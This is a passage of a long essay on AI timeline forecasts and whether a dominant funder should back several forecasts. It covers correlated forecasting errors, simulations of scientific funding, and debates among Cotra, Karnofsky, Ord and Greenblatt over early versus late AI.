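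Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who had also worked in Oxford, rejected the idea that Open Philanthropy was using its influence to promote the two reports. He saw them as honest attempts to work out the truth in public, where others could engage with the reasoning. He granted that it was "confounding" for a big funder's staff to write them, but thought this mattered much less than having the arguments available. Yudkowsky accepted that the authors were earnest, but complained that they hadn't realised how hard it is to stop what funders and friends want to hear from influencing one's beliefs.

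Kokotajlo's 2030 median supports Cotton-Barratt's side of the dispute, since Kokotajlo could not have corrected Cotra's model if she had kept it to herself. In the 2022 survey, people named Cotra more often than any other outside authority. This supports Yudkowsky's side, since it suggests that many readers took her number without correcting anything.

A former researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Open Philanthropy funded, agreed with Yudkowsky about the organisation's rough beliefs around 2020 but not about the pressure to adopt them. He once asked someone at Open Philanthropy for an opinion and was frustrated to get no answer, because staff didn't want grantees "overfitting to their beliefs". He also thought that people deferred to Open Philanthropy mainly because of its reputation for good thinking, and that Yudkowsky's admirers deferred to him for the same reason. His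 experience doesn't refute Yudkowsky's, as different staff may have behaved differently, but a funder that withholds its opinions is at least trying to keep grantees from conforming to them.

It is also unclear whether the report made the field's timelines longer or shorter. Someone who gave Cotra's 2050 estimate a weight of 0.3 would have moved their own forecast from 2034 to about 2039, or from 2080 to 2071. Karnofsky was addressing readers who expected AI later than Cotra did in Marginal Revolution's *Holden Karnofsky emails me on transformative AI* (2022). He argued there that experts' disagreements over details don't justify dismissing the big picture, just as they don't in climate science. If most people who deferred to Cotra had started with later dates than hers, Open Philanthropy shortened the field's timelines.

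### The forecasts in late 2026

Whether the old forecasts were bad depends on what they were forecasts of. Matthew Barnett, who also writes about AI timelines, pointed out that Cotra's definition of transformative AI is extremely demanding. The AI has to make the world economy grow about ten times as fast, assuming people use it wherever it would be profitable. In AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), a podcast interview, Cotra explained that the economy would then double every two and a half years instead of every 25. Barnett still considers a median of about 2050 reasonable for AI that meets this definition, and his own median is 2045.

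| Forecaster | Made in | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight Oxford researchers | 2017 | Human-level AI | 2034 |
| Cotra | 2020 | Economic growth ten times as fast | About 2050 |
| Karnofsky | 2021 | Transformative AI | 2060 |
| Cotra | 2022 | Transformative AI, with a lower bar | About 2040 |
| Cotra | 2023 | AI can do 99% of fully remote jobs | 2036 |
| Karnofsky | 2025 | Transformative AI | About 2031 |

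The world economy is growing far more slowly than 20–30% a year, so no date in the table has failed under the growth definition. Cotra's original forecast of a 10% chance by 2031 is easily consistent with no such growth by 2026. One commenter objected to calling any of these forecasts bad before the event they predict has happened.

The later forecasts look much less accurate for milestones based on what AI can do. In 2021 Karnofsky told Kokotajlo that GPT-3, a language model released the year before, had yet to do anything much like a person doing an economically relevant task. This was one of his reasons for keeping the probability of transformative AI by 2036 below 50%. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) reports that AI systems can now often complete very large programming projects if the results are easy to check. It puts the chance that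 AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028 at slightly below 30%, almost double the researcher's previous estimate. Karnofsky has since shortened his own median timeline by almost three decades and says that Kokotajlo was more correct in their exchange.

The 2050 forecast is therefore not refuted under Barnett's definition, but that doesn't make 2050 a good date to plan around, because AI could become dangerous well before it makes the economy grow ten times as fast. In 2021, Kokotajlo was already arguing for forecasting an AI-induced "point of no return", after which people could no longer change the outcome, and he expected the economic transformation up to five years later. A safety project has to be finished before that point. A grantmaker who used Cotra's median as a deadline would have given researchers too much time even if the median was right.

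Yudkowsky's record is hard to score because he avoids giving dates. He told Cotra that neither of them knew the timing, but that if she insisted on a direction, her timelines were too long. In 2017 he bet at even odds that AI would kill everyone by 1 January 2030, though he said the bet wasn't very serious. In December 2022 he wrote that parents conceiving then "may have a fair chance" of seeing their child reach kindergarten. One commenter took the bet and the remark to imply a median of 2028 to 2030, and reckoned that Cotra would prove closer if AI capable of wiping out humanity came after 2037. On present evidence her timelines were too long, as he said, but he may still prove wrong about how far off they were.

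### Prizes for changing a funder's mind

Two funders have offered prizes for arguments that would change their views about AI. In September 2022 the FTX Future Fund, which got its money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, announced prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million. It published its own probabilities, including a 20% chance of human-level AI by 2043 and 60% by 2100, and offered the largest prizes for arguments that substantially changed those probabilities in either direction. FTX went bankrupt that November, before the fund could award the main prizes.

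Open Philanthropy's AI Worldviews Contest followed in 2023. Its two questions were how likely human-level AI was by 2043 and, if such AI arrived by 2070, how likely an existential catastrophe caused by loss of control would be. Six essays won prizes totalling $225,000, including two top prizes of $50,000 each. One top prize went to Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow, who argued from interest rates that financial markets did not expect transformative AI within 30 years. The other went to Quintin Pope, who argued that human evolution gives no reason to expect AI's abilities to leap suddenly beyond its developers' control.

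Yudkowsky complains that all the prize money went to arguments for later AI or lower risk, and the list of winners confirms this. He thinks this was predictable, because a cautious institution that wants to look open-minded will reward only respectable disagreement. A critic replied that the opposite was just as predictable, since a funder might want more extreme people around to make its own views look moderate. The judges may also have been impartial, if most of the good entries argued for later AI or lower risk.

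The contest seems to have had little effect on grants. The same critic had the impression that Open Philanthropy would not have run it if FTX hadn't collapsed, and that staff weren't excited by the entries. Open Philanthropy's AI spending rose steeply over the following years, which suggests that the winning essays hadn't persuaded it.

### The forecasters it pays

Open Philanthropy has paid for forecasts that disagreed with its own. Yudkowsky suspects that the professional forecasters it hired guessed what it wanted to hear and reported very low odds of fast progress. But forecasters trying to please it would have given much higher numbers. Cotra's report had predicted training runs costing $1 billion by 2025, whereas in 2022 the forecasters expected the most expensive run to cost $35 million in 2024 and $100 million in 2030. Yudkowsky accepted that they may simply have been worse at forecasting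 AI than Open Philanthropy was.

Epoch AI, which received the $68 million grant, employs people who expect AI later than most of the field. In the 2023 dialogue *AI Timelines*, Epoch's Ege Erdil gave a median of 40 years for AI able to do 99% of fully remote jobs. Cotra, still at Open Philanthropy, said 13 years, and Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, said four. A later Epoch AI essay puts its author's median for full automation of remote work at about 20 years. The funder evidently didn't require Epoch's staff to share Cotra's timelines. Redwood Research, where the estimate for 2028 has almost doubled, received a grant of about the same size.

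Open Philanthropy's grantees do not all share one timeline, and its support for Epoch helps keep a serious case for later AI under discussion. But Epoch's work is useful whichever forecast is right, so funding it is not a bet on later AI in the way that funding a doctoral programme would be. A funder can pay people to argue that AI is 20 years away without funding any projects that would take 15 years to mature.

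## What a field loses when its forecasts are not independent

One organisation's bad forecast does limited harm if other people in the field are likely to make different mistakes. According to Premise 4, a field loses this protection when it becomes an epistemic monoculture, in which members share a view because of a common cause other than the evidence. From the outside, a monoculture can look the same as a field that agrees because the evidence is good.

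One way to tell independent agreement from deference or compliance is to ask whether the view would persist if the funder changed its mind. Suppose Coefficient Giving had expected transformative AI in 2030, then announced without giving reasons that it now expected it in 2045. Researchers who had worked out 2030 from data on AI progress would have little reason to change their forecasts. Those who had deferred to the funder would shift their beliefs towards 2045, and those who had only been complying would start to say 2045. The test requires an announcement without reasons because good new evidence should change everyone's forecast.

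The test also has to last several years. If the funder had shaped the field only by choosing whom to support, nobody would change their mind after the announcement. The field's average forecast would instead move as the funder renewed fewer grants to people who expect AI in 2030 and other people replaced them.

Nobody seems to have run this test on AI safety. Cotra's August 2022 update came fairly close, but she published her reasons, and ChatGPT soon gave everyone new evidence.

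*The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* (Duede and Evans, 2024) describes a better natural experiment from the life sciences. When an eminent scientist dies early, their long-time collaborators contribute less to the field and outsiders contribute more. The outsiders tend to use different approaches, and other scientists cite their work unusually often. This happens only where the dead scientist's former students don't control the top journals and grant panels. The biology hadn't changed, so part of the field's earlier agreement probably depended on who was in charge.

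### How many independent forecasts a field has

A government adviser who asks 20 researchers when AI will arrive hopes that their errors will partly cancel out. Suppose each of $n$ forecasts has an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and the average correlation between two people's errors is $r$. The variance of the error in their average forecast is then

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1 + (n-1)r\right].$$

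If the errors were independent, the variance would be $\sigma^2$ divided by the number of forecasters. The correlated group is therefore worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

independent forecasters.

| Average correlation | 20 forecasters are worth | 100 forecasters are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 2.99 | 3.26 |
| 0.8 | 1.23 | 1.25 |

At a correlation of 0.3, asking another 80 people adds almost nothing, because the effective number can never exceed $1/r$, or about 3.3. Reducing the correlation among the original 20 from 0.3 to 0.2 would help more, making them worth 4.2 independent people. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985), which pays special attention to normally distributed errors, likewise found that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones.

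The formula assumes that everyone's errors are about the same size and average out to zero over many questions, and that the adviser takes a simple average. AI timelines fit these assumptions only roughly, because many have a long tail of late dates.

There is no good estimate of $r$ for AI timelines. It can't be estimated from the spread of people's forecasts, because an error that everyone shares shifts all the forecasts and leaves the gaps between them unchanged. Estimating it would take many questions with known answers, but transformative AI will arrive only once. Forecasts of next year's AI systems could serve as a rough substitute.

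A high correlation would also not prove that a field is a monoculture. Experts' opinions can be dependent because they share information, whoever pays them. Clemen (1987) studied this kind of dependence in *Combining Overlapping Information*. Premise 4 concerns only the extra correlation that the funder causes.

Deference to a funder can make researchers' errors highly correlated. Suppose 20 researchers' own forecasts are each typically off by ten years (one standard deviation) and the funder's by five, and all these errors are independent. A researcher who wants the most accurate forecast should give the funder's date a weight of 0.8, which reduces her typical error to about 4.5 years. If all 20 do this, the correlation between their errors becomes 0.8. The average of their forecasts is then typically off by 4.0 years, compared with 2.2 for the average of their original forecasts.

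It would be best for the adviser if each researcher gave the funder a weight of about 0.17. If researchers aim for a weight of 0.3 but count the funder's opinion twice, the effective number of forecasters falls from about 11 to 4. If they also report the forecasts they would have made on their own, the adviser can average those instead.

A single independent forecaster can add a lot to a field whose forecasts are correlated. Suppose the adviser has 20 forecasts with a correlation of 0.8 and adds one that is just as accurate but whose errors are unrelated to theirs. If the adviser gives the new forecast 45% of the weight, the 21 forecasts together are as informative as 2.2 independent ones. A simple average of all 21 is only as informative as 1.4 independent ones.

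This fits premise 5's condition that the first money spent on an unfashionable forecast should produce most of the benefit. But much of that benefit depends on whether anyone gives the dissenter enough weight, which a grant can't guarantee.

### Shared forecasts and shared work

A field can agree on a forecast and still divide its labour. Twenty groups might all think AI is most likely to arrive around 2030 but give it a 25% chance of arriving after 2037. They could agree that 15 will prepare for early AI and five for late AI. Conversely, groups with very different forecasts might all do the same work.

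Wu and O'Connor (2022) point out in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* that scientists who coordinated perfectly would not need to hold different beliefs. Most would work on the most promising theory, while a few labs tested the alternatives and reported the results. Real scientists choose their own topics, partly based on their beliefs, so the alternatives often continue to be tested because scientists' beliefs differ.

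Competition for credit can also spread scientists across different theories, because a scientist who picks an unpopular theory has fewer rivals for any discovery she makes. This incentive is weak for someone preparing for AI in 2045, who may wait two decades to learn whether the work was useful.

Premise 4 therefore covers two losses that can occur separately. The field's forecast is less accurate if researchers make similar errors, and this is the only loss the correlation formula measures. The other loss occurs when researchers do similar work, which leaves the field unprepared if the forecast is wrong.

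### Why temporary disagreement helps

The philosopher Kevin Zollman used a model much like Holman and Bruner's to study how scientists choose what to work on. Simulated scientists use whichever of two methods they think is better, and learn from their own results and those of their contacts. One method succeeds 50% of the time and the other 50.1%, and each scientist tries a method 1,000 times per round. A run of bad luck can make the better method look worse to everyone. They then all stop using it, so nobody produces the results that would correct the mistake.

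Communities with fewer contacts between scientists settled on the better method more often, but took longer. An unlucky result in one place didn't reach everybody, so somebody usually kept testing the better method. Scientists who were slow to change their minds had the same effect. But when scientists were both stubborn and poorly connected, they learned so slowly that the community hardly ever agreed. Zollman concluded in 2010 that science benefits from "transient diversity", or disagreement that lasts long enough for scientists to test the options and then ends.

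*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016) reran Zollman's model with other settings. With six scientists, the advantage of having few contacts shrank to about two percentage points when the better method succeeded 51% of the time, and it disappeared at 53%. With 100 scientists and Zollman's original success rates, fully connected communities chose the better method in 99.1% of runs and took 20 rounds on average. Communities in which each scientist had two contacts always chose it but took 1,977 rounds.

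Rosenstock and colleagues concluded that reducing communication is bad advice, because collecting more data works better and takes much less time. But they found that some temporary disagreement improves inquiry across different versions of the model, although very little may be enough for an easy problem.

A mixture of approaches also did well in a quite different simulation, described in Devezer, Nardin and colleagues' *Scientific discovery in a model-centric framework* (2018). The simulated scientists look for the equation that generated their data. Some make small changes to the accepted equation, some add complications to it, some ignore it and pick another at random, and some repeat the previous experiment. An equal mixture of the four did best when judged on several goals together, including how soon the scientists found the true equation and how long they kept it. Results could also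 be reproducible without the community settling on the true equation.

The historical evidence is weaker than it once seemed. Zollman's main example was the peptic ulcer, which doctors long blamed on stomach acid, though a bacterium is the main cause. According to the usual account, a 1954 study of 1,180 people found no bacteria because it used an unsuitable stain, and this persuaded the field to abandon the bacterial hypothesis for about 30 years. *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann, 2021) analysed the English-language literature from the decade before that study and found that researchers had already largely abandoned the hypothesis.

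Scientists had sensible reasons to give up on bacteria. Early researchers had blamed the wrong ones, others couldn't replicate their results, and an operation that reduced stomach acid seemed to work. The episode still shows how much a field can lose when nearly everyone works on one theory, but it doesn't show that one influential study caused the loss.

Duede and Evans give an example from AI, where early successes with systems that followed explicit logical rules drew interest and funding away from neural networks for decades. But some of this concentration on rule-based systems was sensible, because computers at the time were too weak and data too scarce for neural networks to do well.

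Zollman's model fits research methods better than AI timelines. His scientists learn about a method only by using it, whereas forecasts of 2030 and 2045 will both be tested as the years pass, no matter who gets the grants. Wu and O'Connor accept that disagreement matters less when a test of one theory also gives information about its rivals. The model still partly applies to timelines because somebody has to collect the evidence. If no one gets paid to study what might slow AI down, researchers will mostly see evidence for early dates.

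### When disagreement lasts too long

Wu and O'Connor also describe how too much disagreement can do harm. Scientists keep using worse methods, which in medicine harms patients. Groups can polarise until they stop learning from each other. Companies can exploit the doubt, as the tobacco industry did. Wu and O'Connor see no reason to promote disagreement about whether people are warming the climate, and say that funders may sometimes help by cutting support for fringe research.

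Wu and O'Connor think funders are better placed than individual scientists to organise exploration where a problem needs more of it. A funder could give most of its money to the most promising theories and smaller sums to the others. Labs that work on unpopular theories might need long grants and some compensation for the risk, since they are less likely to make a discovery. Where experts disagree about what is promising, Wu and O'Connor suggest a weighted lottery that gives favoured approaches a better chance of winning.

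A funder who backs a forecast that AI will arrive soon will learn before long whether to stop, but a bet on AI arriving in the 2040s could run for 20 years before anyone is sure it was wrong.

### Simulations of a central funder

In Zollman's model, scientists don't need grants. Shahar Avin, who worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, included a funder in his model in *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration* (2017). The model represents a research field as a landscape divided into squares, each representing a possible project. Neighbouring squares are similar projects, and a square's height is the value of what the project would discover.

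One central body provides all the funding. Grants last between two and seven years, and all projects succeed. When a grant ends, the value of the result goes into a running total, and the scientist applies to work on the best adjacent square. Newcomers apply to work on squares chosen at random. The funder picks from both groups, and any scientist it rejects leaves the field.

A finished project has no value left, so nobody gains by repeating it. In most of Avin's experiments, a major discovery also makes similar projects less valuable and creates a new hill somewhere else on the landscape. The simulations cover 50 years and compare several selection rules:

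| Rule | Whom the funder supports |
|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge | Applicants with the most valuable projects anywhere |
| Past results | Applicants with the most valuable projects among those close to earlier work |
| Past funding | Everyone it already funds, and no newcomers |
| Lottery | Applicants picked at random |
| Triage | Half by past results, and half by lottery among projects far from earlier work |

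Perfect knowledge is a benchmark no real funder could match. The past-results rule represents peer review. It excludes projects more than two squares from earlier work, a limit Avin bases partly on a study of how reviewers score unfamiliar proposals. In that study, scores were highest when about half of a proposal's key terms were new and dropped sharply once more than 70% were.

Avin's earlier draft, *Centralised Funding and the Division of Cognitive Labour*, compares a small landscape of 50 by 50 squares with a large one of 500 by 500. On the small one, the realistic rules performed about equally well, though the lottery was slightly worse because it ignored what the funder had learned from past results. On the large one, the lottery did far better than selection by past results or past funding, because new hills mostly appeared far from earlier work, where only the lottery could reach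 them.

How far the funder can see also matters. On a large landscape of 150 by 150 squares, the lottery beat selection by past results when the funder could judge projects two or three squares away. Triage kept its advantage even when the funder could judge projects four or five squares away. Nobody has mapped the possible projects in AI safety, but there are so many that the large landscape seems a better comparison.

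The model overstates how well lotteries work in one respect, since a real lottery would fund some projects that fail completely. It may also overstate how well expert selection works, because the simulated funder never misjudges a project it can see. A funder that wrongly expected AI by 2030 would undervalue every slow project, including familiar ones.

Sakamoto (2023), in *Is Lottery a Better Way of Resource Distribution Than Baseline Funding?*, objects to how quickly scientists leave in Avin's model. In the model, newcomers with random projects immediately replace rejected scientists, so a lottery keeps bringing in new ideas. In reality, existing labs train many newcomers, who tend to start with similar projects.

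Sakamoto's simulation has 20 scientists. A scientist leaves only after two rounds in a row without doing research. The funder divides part of its budget among the five scientists with the best recent results. It gives the rest either to five lottery winners or to all 20 in equal shares (baseline funding). A newcomer either starts on the same square as an existing scientist or comes from another discipline and starts on a random square.

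After 50 rounds, baseline funding did clearly better than the lottery when fewer than about a fifth of newcomers came from outside. With more outsiders, the lottery did very slightly better. Losing a lottery twice could end a scientist's career before she reached a new hill, whereas a small steady income let her continue working. But in the model, half the money buys half the research, and Sakamoto accepts that a very small grant might pay for none.

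In both simulations, funders usually did better when they gave some money without judging the projects than when they gave all of it based on past results. But when no newcomers came from outside, Sakamoto's funder did better awarding everything by competition than holding a lottery.

Avin and Sakamoto vary how one funder chooses, but not how many funders there are, so their results aren't evidence that a field needs more funders. A dominant funder could adopt triage or baseline funding by itself, and ten funders that all relied on past results might leave the same hills unexplored.

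### Poor forecasts and outside checks

An independent forecast adds little if it is bad. Suppose one forecaster is typically off by five years and another by 15, and their errors are independent. Giving the better forecaster 90% of the weight produces a combined forecast that is typically off by 4.7 years, barely better than five. With equal weights, it is typically off by 7.9 years. Paying for the poor forecast therefore helps slightly if people know how poor it is, but does real harm if they don't. The money might be better spent on improving the good forecast.

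This objection is strong against supporting every view, but weaker against supporting work on late AI timelines. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey of experts shows that informed people do hold such timelines. A funder can also support the best work arguing for them without paying anyone to argue badly.

People outside a field can correct its public forecasts too. An adviser who distrusts AI safety researchers can look at that survey, or at what interest rates imply about when investors expect AI to transform the economy. These forecasts can make up for much of the information lost to deference if their errors are mostly unrelated to the field's. They are probably not fully independent of the field's forecasts, because everyone is watching the same AI systems improve.

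Outside forecasters can't do the field's work, however. If funders in the late 2020s prepare almost entirely for AI by 2030 and it arrives in 2045, an accurate outside forecast won't make up for a lack of trained researchers.

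## Whether a dominant funder should back several forecasts

Premise 5 involves a trade-off between a loss in direct value and a gain in the field's judgement, and nobody has measured the gain. The model below uses invented numbers to illustrate roughly how large the gain would have to be to offset the loss.

A field has two forecasts, early AI and late AI. A funder supplies a share $m$ of the field's money and gives a fraction $s$ of its budget to bets on early AI, which it thinks do slightly more good per dollar. The total value of its giving is

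$$V(s) = m[as + b(1-s)] - k\left[m\left(s-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right]^2.$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the direct values of a dollar spent on early and late bets, and $k$ sets the cost of tilting the field towards one forecast. If the other funders split their money evenly, $m(s-\tfrac{1}{2})$ is the amount by which early AI's share of all the field's money exceeds a half. Doubling that tilt quadruples its cost. The best fraction is

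$$s^* = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{a-b}{2km},$$

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. With $a = 1.2$, $b = 1$ and $k = 1$, the results are:

| Funder's share of the field's money | Best fraction for early AI |
|---|---|
| 10% | 100% |
| 20% | 100% |
| 54% | 69% |
| 72% | 64% |

The last two rows use Coefficient Giving's expected share of the listed money for 2026 and its actual share for 2025. A funder with 20% of the money is exactly at the threshold above which splitting its budget is better than backing one forecast. Every funder above that threshold should bring the share of the field's money on early AI to 60%, and a bigger funder can do so by putting a smaller fraction of its own budget on early AI.

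With $k = 1$, a field that put all its money on early AI would lose 0.25 out of a direct value of 1.2, or about a fifth. That estimate may be too pessimistic, but a funder with 72% of the money should still split its budget if the loss would be more than about 6%, and one with 54% should do so if it would be more than about 8%.

The gap between $a$ and $b$ matters just as much, and the argument for spreading bets is much stronger when the two options are nearly equal in direct value. If early bets do 50% more good per dollar instead of 20% more, the funder with 72% should give 85% of its budget to early AI, and the one with 54% should give 96%.

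Nobody has measured $k$ for AI safety, so a funder should use its average guess rather than assume zero. The average is enough because total value falls linearly as $k$ rises. A funder that has 72% of the money and thinks $k$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 should use 0.5, and so put 78% of its budget on early AI.

The model assumes constant returns, whereas falling returns would favour a split even without field effects. It also treats an even division as the healthiest one, although a field with good evidence for early AI should probably lean that way. And it assumes that the rest of the field is balanced. If the other funders put a fraction $r$ of their money on early AI, the best fraction becomes

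$$s^* = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{a-b}{2km} - \frac{(1-m)(r-\frac{1}{2})}{m}.$$

The funder with 72% of the money should give early AI 44% of its budget if everyone else backs early AI, and 83% if everyone else backs late AI. A funder with 20% of the money should give its whole budget to late AI if everyone else backs early AI, even though it thinks those grants do less good directly.

### Worldview diversification

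Coefficient Giving already divides its money on principle, and its published reasons help show whether it accepts anything like premise 5. In *Worldview Diversification (2016)*, Karnofsky defined a worldview as a set of highly debatable beliefs, whether about facts, values or methods, that favours a certain kind of giving.

Karnofsky relied heavily on diminishing returns. He guessed that, past a certain point, giving a cause ten times as much money would do only about twice as much good. If one worldview is five times as good as each of nine others, putting ten units of money into the best one achieves 10 units of good, while putting one unit into each of the ten achieves 5 + 9 = 14. He accepted that this argument for spreading money fails when one worldview is better by orders of magnitude.

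He also imagined people with different values making a deal before any of them knew who would end up rich. They would probably agree that whoever became rich should pay for everyone's causes, up to the point where returns fall sharply. His other, practical reasons were that an organisation familiar with several causes can change direction quickly, advise a wider range of donors and apply what it learns in one area to another.

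Some of this applies to AI timelines. Returns to funding diminish there too, and a funder that kept a programme for the case where advanced AI arrives late could expand it quickly if the evidence changed.

In 2018, Open Philanthropy considered two ways of dividing its capital among worldviews. It could treat them as agents with different goals who bargain over the budget, or as beliefs about facts to which it could assign probabilities. AI timelines are clearly beliefs about facts, so the bargaining approach is less relevant to them. Open Philanthropy also suggested that if two worldviews were equally appealing but 99% of the world's philanthropy followed one of them, fairness might be a reason to favour the other. The model also supports favouring a neglected forecast when everyone else has backed the same one, but for reasons unrelated to fairness.

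Coefficient Giving now works with four worldviews:

- Global Health and Wellbeing, which favours measurable gains, often for very poor people.
- Global Catastrophic Risk, which tries to prevent unlikely events that would do extraordinary harm.
- Scientific and Technological Progress, which looks for improvements that compound.
- Animal-Inclusive, which extends moral concern to other species.

Coefficient Giving's AI and biosecurity funds both belong to its Global Catastrophic Risk division, as the introduction to *A Personal Letter from George Rosenfeld on Transformative AI* (2026) explains. All the rival AI timelines fall within that division, so Coefficient Giving could follow its policy and still base its whole AI budget on a 2030 timeline.

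A single AI forecast can also influence several worldviews. Coefficient Giving recently gave GiveWell $1 billion, partly because it believes AI could transform global health. According to *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell USD1 billion*, short AI timelines now help set the budgets for bed nets and vaccination.

None of the stated reasons for diversifying is about what researchers in a field believe. Karnofsky hoped that working in many causes would affect "the general dialogue around philanthropy", but he was thinking of donors. The current page mentions protection against intellectual blind spots, meaning those of Coefficient Giving's own staff.

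One of Karnofsky's minor points comes closer to premise 2. A funder with a single long-shot bet may never have a success, or may have one by luck, and either way outsiders can't tell how much weight its views deserve. Several bets would give them a better record to judge by. Backing several AI forecasts would help in the same way, although a bet on AI in the 2040s won't add to the funder's record for a long time.

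Both approaches lead to similar advice for small donors. Karnofsky didn't think diversification made sense for someone giving $100 or even $100,000 a year, and Coefficient Giving still says that smaller donors can reasonably focus on one area. But Karnofsky's reason was that small gifts don't run into diminishing returns, whereas in the share model small donors concentrate because they can't influence the field.

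Coefficient Giving's AI teams plan for different timelines, but its forecast affects how it finds projects as well as which ones it prefers. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* explains that as its timelines shortened, its staff spent more time on strategy and on headhunting to fill gaps that applicants weren't filling. They closed an open request for proposals to free up staff for this work. The change may well have produced better projects, but headhunters start from the funder's own idea of what is missing, whereas anyone can answer an open request, including people who expect AI to arrive late.

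### Ord's case for a portfolio

Toby Ord argued in his March 2026 essay for Forethought that people planning for AI should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones. His median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from three years to a hundred. He reasons that because well-informed people disagree so widely, anyone with a narrow range must think it very unlikely that some of their peers see things more clearly.

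Ord thinks people working on the transition to advanced AI probably undervalue projects that need five years or more. His example is a book, which takes about five years to plan, sell to a publisher, write, publish and have some effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI in that time at one in five, so a new book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. He once thought he had no time to write another book after *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk, but now thinks he overestimated the strength of that argument.

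The calculation works for any slow project. If $p is the probability that AI arrives before the project pays off, the project has to be $1/(1-p)$ times as good as a quick alternative that would pay off in time. At Ord's 20%, that is 1.25 times. Someone who gives even odds of AI within five years needs a project twice as good, which can still be possible. Ord guesses that when a person's best option takes five to ten years, it remains the best about half the time after they allow for AI timelines.

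He supports this with examples of projects that grew. Giving What We Can, which he and William MacAskill launched in 2009 to encourage giving to effective charities, now has more than 10,000 members. Hundreds of people now work on AI governance, a phrase he didn't know ten years ago. Both examples are successes, and including slow projects that came to nothing would lower the average.

Some funders seem to apply a much larger discount. Funders have several times told a supporter of reprogenetics, the use of genetic technology in human reproduction, that AI will arrive too soon for reprogenetics to matter. The supporter replied that it should make a difference whether the chance of such AI within 20 years is 90% or 40%. If the work takes 20 years to pay off, it keeps 10% of its value in the first case and 60% in the second.

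Ord accepts that people should give early AI somewhat more attention than its probability alone would justify, because the world is least prepared for it. He thinks governments do far too little of this hedging. But he suspects that AI safety specialists may have gone beyond hedging and begun to bet on early AI. He isn't sure, since it is hard to see the whole portfolio.

Ord recommended specialisation in an interview that August, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin 2026). He argued that individuals don't each need to prepare for every date AGI might arrive, as long as governments and the AI safety community make sure somebody is working on each plausible one. He suggested that a town near a volcano similarly needs an evacuation plan in case the volcano erupts this year and earthworks in case it erupts in ten years.

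Nearly all of this concerns direct value. Ord asks how much a slow project is worth when it might come too late, and a funder could agree with his answer while rejecting premises 2 to 4. His answer still supports premise 5, because if slow projects are worth more than funders assume, the gap between $a$ and $b$ is smaller and a funder gives up less value by spreading bets.

Ord also describes an effect on the field that depends little on how accurate forecasts are. If the public associates AI safety with a particular year and that year passes quietly, people may dismiss the whole community. He expects some of this in 2027 because of the scenario *AI 2027*, even though the year was never meant as a sharp prediction. He warns that people who work on AI risk could have lost much of their influence by 2035. A field that had visibly prepared for later dates would be harder to dismiss, so this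 risk belongs in $k$.

### The case for concentrating on early AI

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, agreed with Ord that timelines should be broad, but argued that most people should still focus on early AI. He gives a 25% chance that AI research will be fully automated within two and a half years. He also thinks effort achieves more if AI comes early, because fewer people are preparing for it, the danger is greater, and it is easier to plan for a world that has barely changed.

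Greenblatt also argues that work aimed at early AI remains fairly useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at late AI is less useful if AI comes early. In the earlier example of a two-year project and a new research field, the project was better when the chance of early AI was above 37.5%. If the project's results carried over well enough to be worth 5 units instead of 2 when AI comes late, that threshold would fall to 23%.

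Good transfer would also reduce $k$, because a field that had prepared only for early AI would cope better if AI came late. So it weakens premise 5 both by making the second bet relatively worse and by making uniformity less harmful. This is probably the most serious objection to premise 5, though Greenblatt offered it as a judgement and gave no examples. Transfer is also likely to vary. A researcher who tests today's models will still have her skills in 2040, but her results may be useless by then. And transfer between projects doesn't help a government adviser whose 20 experts all make the same forecasting error.

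One reader doubted that focusing on early AI does little harm if AI comes late, because AI companies use the same forecast to justify pushing the technology forward. Another replied that the companies would push ahead regardless of the justification.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, compares full automation of AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. It defines leverage as a strategy's expected impact if a given scenario occurs, regardless of how likely that scenario is. It finds that people's direct work on preventing an AI takeover has the most leverage if AI arrives near the start of a two-to-ten-year range, while money for the same goal has the most if AI arrives near the end.

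Money is less useful in the 2027 scenario because nobody could train enough researchers or start enough projects to absorb tens of billions of dollars in time. By 2035 funders might be able to hire as many AI workers as they could afford, and humans could safely control them. Resources can also grow in the meantime. The effective altruism community has historically grown by 10–25% a year, and at that rate it would be two to six times as large after eight years.

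The note also estimates that a future without an AI takeover would be 30–50% more valuable in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one, mainly because a slower transition makes an extreme concentration of power less likely. Cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore do as much good as cutting it by up to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario. These figures rest on guesses, such as how much influence authoritarian governments will have, so they are a weak basis for a budget.

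Greenblatt was mostly discussing how people should spend their time, so he and Forethought could both be right. Experienced researchers could concentrate on early AI while a rich funder paid for things that take longer. But the division can't be complete, since most grants pay for people's time. Greenblatt had most sympathy for a different objection, that much of the work should go towards improving how well the future goes if humanity avoids a takeover, and that this work can achieve more if AI comes late. He was unconvinced but very uncertain.

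Michael Dickens disagrees with Ord about the present balance. He thinks the field still hedges too little against early AI, with relatively too much work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) and too little on slowing AI down. *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* (Dickens 2025) considers the dangers that would remain even if alignment were solved, such as misuse, mass unemployment and the mistreatment of AI systems. The usual proposal for each is more research, but Dickens has seen almost no research reports on how these problems would get solved if only a few years were left. His best answer is to pause AI.

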